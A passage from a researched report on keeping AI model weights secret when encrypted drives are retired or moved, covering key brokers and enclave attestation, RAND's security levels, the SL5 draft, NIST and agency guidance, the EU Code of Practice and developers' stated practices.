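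3. The broker finds a valid signature and seals the data key to the attacker's transport key.
4. The attacker opens the data key and decrypts the drive on an ordinary computer.

Pogorelec explains that the broker cannot tell whether a valid signature comes from the processor or from someone who has extracted its key. The developer's own security may not help, because if the broker accepts every genuine processor of a certain type, the attacker can buy a used server of that type and extract its key at home. The secrecy of every retired drive then depends on processors the developer has never owned.

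There appears to be no public case of anyone stealing model weights this way. The attack takes skill and equipment, and the attacker has to be able to reach the broker. But a thief who has the encrypted drives has plenty of time to prepare. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list this among the risks of stolen ciphertext and call it "harvest now, decrypt later". The thief can keep the drives until someone publishes an easier attack on a processor that the broker still accepts.

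#### What the broker can do about it

A broker can reject a valid signature. It can revoke a processor after someone extracts its key, or refuse a whole generation, as it might for AMD's Milan. Revocation works only if the operator knows about the theft, and it blocks only later requests, so one successful request before then lets the attacker decrypt the drive permanently.

Listing approved processors is a stronger defense because it doesn't require the operator to discover a theft. Chuang and colleagues recommend allowing only individual processors known to be in secure places. A key from a used server would then be useless, and the attacker would need one from a listed machine. The operator has to remove retired servers from the list, though, or the attacker can buy one and extract its key.

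The broker can also try to confirm where a server is, as some blockchain projects that rely on enclaves began to do after TEE.fail. But an attestation by itself identifies the server's software and hardware, not its location. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, a protocol for connecting securely to an enclave. An attacker could divert a connection from the legitimate server to a compromised one without the other party noticing. None of the seven ways Sardar's team tested of tying the attestation to the connection prevented this. It is unclear whether the attack affects the Weight Custody Manifest, which also seals the key to the enclave that requested it.

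The broker could also require evidence from outside the enclave. It could accept requests only from the developer's own network, require an ordinary credential as well as the attestation, or ask a person to approve the release of a valuable model's key. An attacker would then have to defeat both the attestation and the added check. But a credential stored on a retired boot drive adds no protection unless the operator has revoked it.

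The broker can refuse to unwrap any data key that only retired drives still use, so even a perfect forgery should fail. The developer has to know which keys those are, which is easier if it encrypts each copy separately. If it no longer needs anything protected by a key encryption key, destroying every copy of that key is safer still, because an intruder could change the broker's rules but could not restore the key.

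### A key that never leaves the enclave

A developer can avoid the broker by generating the key inside the enclave and never releasing it. Someone who finds an old drive then can't get the key by sending a broker a forged attestation report, and no administrator can release it by editing a policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this design.

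Some enclaves have no permanent storage of their own, so a key held only in their memory is lost when the server restarts or loses power. If there is no other copy of the key, the developer loses the weights too. Some processors can wrap the key under a secret built into the chip and store the result on a drive. The key then survives a restart, but not the failure of that processor.

Several enclaves can hold the same key and pass it to a replacement when one fails, much as Google's machines share the top key of its storage system. Like a broker, these enclaves have to check the replacement's attestation, so they face the same danger of forgery.

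Each additional enclave is another machine from which someone could extract the key. Secret Network, a blockchain, gave the same master key to the enclaves of all its validators, the computers that run the network. Chuang and colleagues extracted a private key from a single enclave and used it to obtain the master key.

| | Key held by a broker | Key held by one enclave | Key shared by several enclaves |
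|---|---|---|---|
| What a buyer of an old drive needs | A forged attestation that the broker accepts, or control of the broker | The key from that particular enclave, while it still exists | The key from any of the enclaves, or a forged attestation that one of them accepts |
| If one server fails | Another approved server can get the key | The weights may be lost | The other enclaves still have the key |
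| How the owner makes old drives unreadable | Destroys every copy of the key at the broker and in backups | Stops the enclave and destroys any stored copy of the key | Stops all the enclaves and destroys any stored copies |

A key that never leaves one enclave suits temporary files and caches well, because the developer can recreate them if the key is lost. For the only copy of a model that cost $200 million to train, the risk of losing the key is probably worse than the risk that someone will forge an attestation to open an old drive. The developer can back up that key in a hardware security module or a safe, but the secrecy of the retired drives then depends on the backup as well as the enclave.

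## From RAND's security levels to NIST's drafts: what guidance says about drives leaving

How well a developer needs to protect its keys depends on who is likely to want its weights. In its 2024 study, RAND sorted attackers into five groups and described the security that might stop each. US agencies, the European Union and an industry task force have since published advice. Most of it recommends encrypting stored weights and guarding the keys, but little covers what happens when an encrypted drive leaves the building.

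### RAND's five levels

RAND based its security levels on interviews with about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The levels are benchmarks, and RAND warns against treating them as a complete standard or a set of compliance rules.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Encryption of stored weights | Keys | Copies |
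|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | At least 128-bit, as a best effort | No specific rule | Staff should keep sensitive data on company systems |
| 2 | Professional hackers making moderate efforts | At least 256-bit | In a key management system | On servers only, with the same rules for every copy |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and dishonest staff | As level 2 | On dedicated devices | In a few centrally managed places |
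| 4 | Most operations by leading state agencies | As level 2, plus protection in use | Generated and kept inside an enclave | On physically separate systems |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | As level 4 | No recovery if lost | On an isolated network or in a special tamper-resistant device |

At level 1 the cipher is strong enough, but because encryption is only "best effort," a developer can reach this level while some copies stay in plaintext. The developer therefore cannot assume that any particular drive holds only ciphertext.

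Level 2 is much stricter. Weights have to stay on servers with built-in encryption and must not become "an arbitrary file on an arbitrary file system". All keys go into a key management system; RAND gives Google's Keystore as an example. Researchers may still copy weights to other servers without telling anyone, so the developer has to block copies that break the rules or regularly search its network for them.

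Such a search finds files but misses deleted data in a drive's free space and in the stale pages of an SSD. If a researcher decrypts a model and later deletes it, the drive may pass the next search with most of the plaintext still on it. Level 2 therefore does not give a developer good enough records to release its drives.

The records improve at level 3 because researchers can no longer make their own copies. RAND would let at most 20 people copy the full weights. Each copy would need a record and approval from several people, including a senior executive. Devices that store weights or keys may not run less secure programs or serve other organizations. This rules out ordinary cloud storage, where one drive holds many customers' files, and gives the developer a definite set of drives to track.

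RAND doubts that 1% of a model's weights would be much use to a thief, but thinks 25% might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities, because many models consist of partly separate "expert" networks. It stresses that the field is young and that these judgments may change. If they are right, losing one drive from a large storage pool is a small risk, but losing a pallet of drives from it could be a serious one.

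At level 4, the key never leaves the enclave that generated it. RAND wants that enclave to withstand physical attacks. GPU enclaves did not in 2024, and TEE.fail later showed that enclaves on server processors do not either.

Level 5 also rules out any way to recover a lost key. This addresses the risk of what RAND calls "break glass" access, where a few people in operations, legal or compliance can reach every key in an emergency. Such access bypasses most other defenses, and some of these people know little about technology and are easier to deceive. An emergency copy of the key is an attractive target for someone who has bought old drives because it may exist for as long as the company does.

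The rule conflicts with Chandramouli and Hibbard's advice to back up encryption keys. The rule is easier to accept for old checkpoints, which the developer may be happy to lose, than for the only copy of a model.

### Why a full-size drive could not leave at level 5

One of the two storage options at level 5 is a network with no connection to the outside world. RAND sets these conditions for taking any information out of it:

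- Several people review and approve each removal, and removals are rare.
- The information is encrypted, with at least 256-bit encryption.
- It travels on a device that is easy to destroy and has less than a hundredth of the capacity needed for the full weights.
- No more than 50 GB leaves per month, counting every route.

A trillion-parameter model takes up 2 TB at 2 bytes per parameter, so the largest permitted device would hold 20 GB. For its limits on network traffic, RAND advises developers to assume 4 bits per weight, because a thief could copy the weights in that form and still have a good model. Applying the same assumption to devices would lower the limit to 5 GB, which is slightly more than a DVD holds, and RAND suggests optical discs.

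A 30 TB SSD is 1,500 times too large by the first calculation and 6,000 times by the second. Encrypting the drive would not exempt it, since the rules already require encryption for everything that leaves. A full drive would also use up 50 years of the monthly allowance. The operator would presumably have to destroy its failed drives inside the secure area.

The limit on capacity is useful even if a key leaks, because each device that has left exposes no more than 1% of the model. The monthly limit is weaker than it looks. At 50 GB a month, someone who deceived the reviewers every time could remove a 4-bit copy of a trillion-parameter model in ten months.

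RAND makes one exception, for a device similar to a hardware security module that would store the weights themselves. The device could run or fine-tune the model but never output the weights, so the developer could move it out of the isolated network. In 2024, RAND knew of no such device and considered level 5 as a whole unachievable. RAND's specification also mistakenly requires "Security Level 6" of the US standard FIPS 140-3, which has only four levels.

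### Does encryption fail once someone has the drive?

RAND states that encryption alone is not enough to keep sensitive data from an attacker with physical access. Most of the attacks it gives as reasons depend on a computer that its owner keeps using, though the statement, taken literally, would rule out ever releasing an encrypted drive.

| Attack | What it depends on | Does it work on a drive that never returns? |
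|---|---|---|
| A hidden device records what someone types | A legitimate user entering a password later | No |
| Malicious software copies the data | A legitimate user unlocking the drive later | No |
| A hidden camera records a password, which opens a copy of the drive | A password that unlocks the data | Yes, if the data has such a password |
| Someone reads the key from a computer's memory chips | A machine that is running or has only just stopped | No, unless the machine also wrote the key to the drive |

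The first two attacks are cheap. RAND mentions an $80 USB device that types commands into a computer and a $180 cable with a hidden remote-control chip. Neither helps an attacker who has obtained a retired drive, because the owner will never unlock it again.

The camera attack does apply to retired drives. In RAND's example, a spy copies an encrypted laptop drive in a hotel room and opens the copy with a password recorded by a camera. Someone who buys a retired drive can do the same if a password protects the data and somebody recorded it, even years earlier. Encrypting the data with a random key held in a key management service prevents this, provided that no stolen credential still works there.

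From level 3 upward, RAND relies on the size of the weights as a defense, which selling encrypted drives also weakens. One of its options at level 3 is to let researchers run any code on a server that sends out no more than 400 KB per hour. At that rate, sending out 0.5 TB of weights would take more than 140 years. Someone who already has the encrypted drive needs only the 256-bit key, which is 32 bytes and would take about a third of a second to send.

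An intruder who already has the encrypted drives therefore needs only the key from the network. RAND makes a similar point about side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from a machine's power use, radio signals or sounds. Many experts consider these attacks far too slow for stealing a whole model, but they can reveal the key that decrypts one. A developer that limits its network traffic but sells its encrypted drives still lets out the encrypted weights, which are most of the data an intruder needs.

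RAND's warning applies in full to drives that come back. A repair depot could return a drive with altered firmware, which the operator would then connect to a working server. An operator that sends drives away for repair should not put those drives back into machines that handle weights.

### Rubbish bins and forgotten checkpoints

RAND lists waste disposal among the common ways to get physical access to data. If a company throws out storage devices without wiping or destroying them, attackers have an easy, low-risk opportunity. RAND does not say how much encryption would change this.

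RAND warns more specifically that a developer may protect the main copy of its weights well but forget extra copies, such as training checkpoints, other files left over from the run, or a researcher's temporary copy. It gives examples from other fields. A laptop stolen from a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee held records on 17.5 million people, and attackers reached Uber's user data through backups in a less secure system. A forgotten checkpoint is especially troublesome when a drive is retired, because no one knows to look for it.

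Given these warnings, it is odd that RAND's detailed list of measures has no entry for retired drives. Level 2 calls for shredding printed documents but does not mention disks. Disposal comes in only through other standards that RAND cites:

- **Level 3** includes the measures in NIST's SP 800-171, under which organizations must sanitize or destroy storage media holding controlled government information before disposal or reuse.
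- **Level 4** adds FedRAMP High, the strictest US government baseline for ordinary cloud services, which also covers sanitization.
- **Level 5** calls for protection equivalent to that for top secret intelligence. For classified SSDs, the National Security Agency (NSA) generally requires physical destruction into particles of about 2 mm.

A developer that followed every reference would therefore sanitize its drives from level 3 up and probably shred them at level 5, even if they held only ciphertext.

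In a later catalog of AI security measures, RAND recommends hardware-based encryption for stored weights. A self-encrypting drive might meet that recommendation. It would also give an operator that encrypts weights in the application a separate key to destroy when it retires each drive.

### The SL5 standard: weights on encrypted drives between sites

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project, is trying to turn level 5 into practical requirements. According to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group's members include decision-makers at AI laboratories, data center operators, chip suppliers and security specialists. The task force wants US laboratories to be able to switch to level 5 within three to six months of deciding to, but it has no power to impose its standard.

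*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft published in March, would put all systems that handle the most sensitive weights in "Weight Enclaves". These are isolated groups of machines, each in a single building, and differ from the processor-based enclaves that receive keys from a broker. Hardware would limit how much data could leave each Weight Enclave over the network, so that stealing the weights that way would take too long.

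The same limit, which exists to keep weights off the network, stops the developer from sending them to its own machines in another city. Thiergart and colleagues therefore require any transfer above the limit to use encrypted physical media.

This differs sharply from RAND's approach, in which only small devices or the special module may leave an isolated network. Still, it does not amount to approval for selling encrypted drives, because the drives travel between guarded buildings and Thiergart and colleagues also call for physical safeguards in transit.

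If a thief steals a drive in transit, however, its weights are about as safe as those on a well-encrypted retired drive. The developer can also use a new key for each trip and destroy that key on arrival, so a thief who copied the drive on the way would have only days to get the key, whereas a retired drive's key can be stolen for as long as it exists.

Regular transfers would create many chances to lose a drive. Thiergart and colleagues speculate about a form of training in which sites exchange updates on physical media every day. They list as an open question whether encrypted network links could be made safe enough to use instead, and acknowledge that the rule may make training across several sites infeasible.

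#### Keys and plaintext under the draft

Thiergart and colleagues want each AI chip in a Weight Enclave to store keys in its own secure component that the server cannot read. Operations involving the keys would need two people, at least one from the most thoroughly vetted staff.

Data would arrive at the chip encrypted, and the chip would encrypt it again before passing it to the server. If this worked, swap files, crash dumps and caches on the server's drives would hold only ciphertext, because the server would never have any plaintext weights to write. That would remove most of the accidental plaintext copies left by a training cluster. Current chips fall short because, as Thiergart and colleagues note, the memory isolation in NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs still depends on an enclave in the server's processor. They add that new hardware features take years to develop.

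The draft's lack of a section on disposing of storage media doesn't mean that the task force considers encrypted drives safe to sell. Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft as a supplement to SP 800-53, NIST's main catalog of security controls, and covered only measures that organizations must begin years in advance. They plan to build the full version on existing government baselines, which include rules for media.

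### What US security agencies advise

In April 2024 the NSA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from four allied countries published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*. They recommend encrypting weights at rest and keeping the keys in a hardware security module. They also recommend storing the weights in isolation, such as in a protected vault, a separate restricted zone or a hardware security module. The last option makes more sense for keys than for weights, since an ordinary module cannot hold terabytes.

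The agencies also want organizations to plan to irretrievably delete models and keys once a process has finished with them. This would help with temporary copies, but it is hard to do on an SSD because stale pages can keep deleted data.

The May 2025 guidance, *AI Data Security*, deals more directly with retired drives. The same three US agencies, with partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommend AES-256 encryption and storage devices with certified cryptography. They also say that before reusing or retiring a working drive that stored or processed AI data, an organization should erase it by destroying its encryption key, erasing its flash blocks or overwriting it.

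The agencies thus ask for erasure as well as encryption. Their advice is about data used to train and run AI systems and does not single out weights, but the same drives often hold both. It also covers only working drives, which excludes many drives returned under warranty.

### When destroying a key counts as sanitization

The agencies refer readers to NIST's SP 800-88, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, for details on erasing a drive. Revision 2, which NIST finalized in September 2025, keeps cryptographic erase (destroying the key) as a recognized method.

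Encryption alone therefore doesn't make a drive sanitized. If a developer encrypts its checkpoints in the application and still uses the key, the retired drive holds protected data but nobody has erased it. The main conditions for relying on cryptographic erase go back to the 2014 edition:

1. The owner encrypted all the sensitive data before storing it on the drive. If encryption began later, the owner must have sanitized the drive first.
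2. The owner knows where the data keys or the keys that wrap them are, and can sanitize every copy.
3. If copies of a key exist outside the drive, for example in a backup, the owner is highly confident about how they were stored and managed.

Morgan Stanley's branch servers would have failed the first condition.

The conditions about keys are harder to meet when the encryption happens outside the drive, because a command to the drive cannot destroy a key held in a remote key management service. The developer has to destroy that key in the service, its backups and any server that still holds it, and can do so only if no other files depend on it.

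### NIST's draft on AI data centers

The newest US text is the draft SP 800-239, which Guo and Tomlinson published in July 2026 and opened for comments until September 25. They name model theft as a major threat and discuss defenses including end-to-end encryption, security chips that protect keys, and enclaves. They do not set a key length for stored weights or say who should hold the keys.

Guo and Tomlinson also note that disk failures are common in large AI data centers and that the storage system can hide them from training jobs. A technician still has to remove the failed disk, and the draft has no advice on what to do with it. They write that established standards for AI data center security are lacking, and they intend the draft as groundwork for fuller guidelines, which may cover disposal.

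For now, an AI developer has to combine two NIST drafts, because neither specifically addresses model weights on drives that leave. Chandramouli and Hibbard cover such drives in general, and Guo and Tomlinson cover the threat to models.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, has the most specific measures for encrypting weights of any text linked to a law. Its security measures are for developers of the most capable models, those that pose what the EU calls systemic risk. Developers that sign this part of the Code agree to protect unpublished weights in several ways:

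- They keep a secure register of every device and location where the weights are stored.
- They encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, as appropriate, with at least 256-bit security and with the keys in a Trusted Platform Module, a type of security chip.
- They decrypt the weights only for legitimate use, and only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off.
- They use enclaves where appropriate.

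The rule about memory is especially useful for retired drives because a developer that follows it cannot leave decrypted weights in a cache or temporary file on an SSD. Encrypting the main file does not protect these accidental copies. The register would also help the developer identify which drives have held weights, if it keeps entries for drives that no longer hold them.

Keeping keys in a security chip protects a drive that the operator sells without its server, but the operator has to clear the chip before selling the whole server. Signatories may use other measures that achieve the same aim, so they should be able to use a key management service for storage spread over many machines.

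The Code requires signatories to keep protecting a model until they publish its weights or securely delete them, so old checkpoints remain covered after the developer stops using them. It has no separate procedure for disposing of drives, and it is less clear whether ciphertext on a sold drive counts as deleted while the key still exists. Destroying the key before the sale would be the safest way to meet the requirement.

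### Which of these texts bind anyone

Signing the EU Code is voluntary, but Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Developers can sign the Code to show that they comply, and those that don't sign must show it by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

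California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights. It does not prescribe encryption or a method of disposal.

The American texts are mostly advisory for private companies. NIST's guidelines apply to federal agencies, and Guo and Tomlinson say other organizations may use theirs voluntarily. A contract can make such guidance binding, as when a defense contractor agrees to follow SP 800-171. But SP 800-171 covers controlled government information, so it usually wouldn't apply to a company's own model weights. The RAND levels and the SL5 draft bind a developer only if it promises to meet them.

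### What developers say they do

Some developers have made promises of that kind. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind matched the dangerous capabilities it tests for with recommended security levels based on RAND's. A model that could greatly speed up AI research, for example, would need stronger protection than one that could make major cyberattacks at least ten times cheaper. The framework has no procedure for encrypting or retiring drives, though Google's general practice of sanitizing drives presumably covers those that hold its models.

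Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 lists encryption among the measures the company expected to need for its third safety level, along with physical security and limits on access to weights. When Anthropic activated that level in May 2025 for Claude Opus 4, it emphasized limits on outgoing network traffic, which take advantage of the weights' large size. These limits work best if the company also keeps encrypted copies from leaving on old drives.

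OpenAI has come closest to discussing drives. In *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (May 2024), it called for weights to stay encrypted until they reach the GPU. It also said advanced AI would need data destruction requirements and a ban on carrying data-bearing devices in or out of data centers. A strict ban would keep even encrypted drives on site until someone destroyed them. OpenAI presented these measures as goals for the industry and did not say it already followed them.

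A month later, OpenAI described some of its current practices in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*. It stored credentials and other secrets in key management services and required several people to approve access to storage containing sensitive weights. The paper did not explain how OpenAI disposed of the underlying drives, many of which were in Microsoft's data centers and therefore subject to Microsoft's shredding policy.
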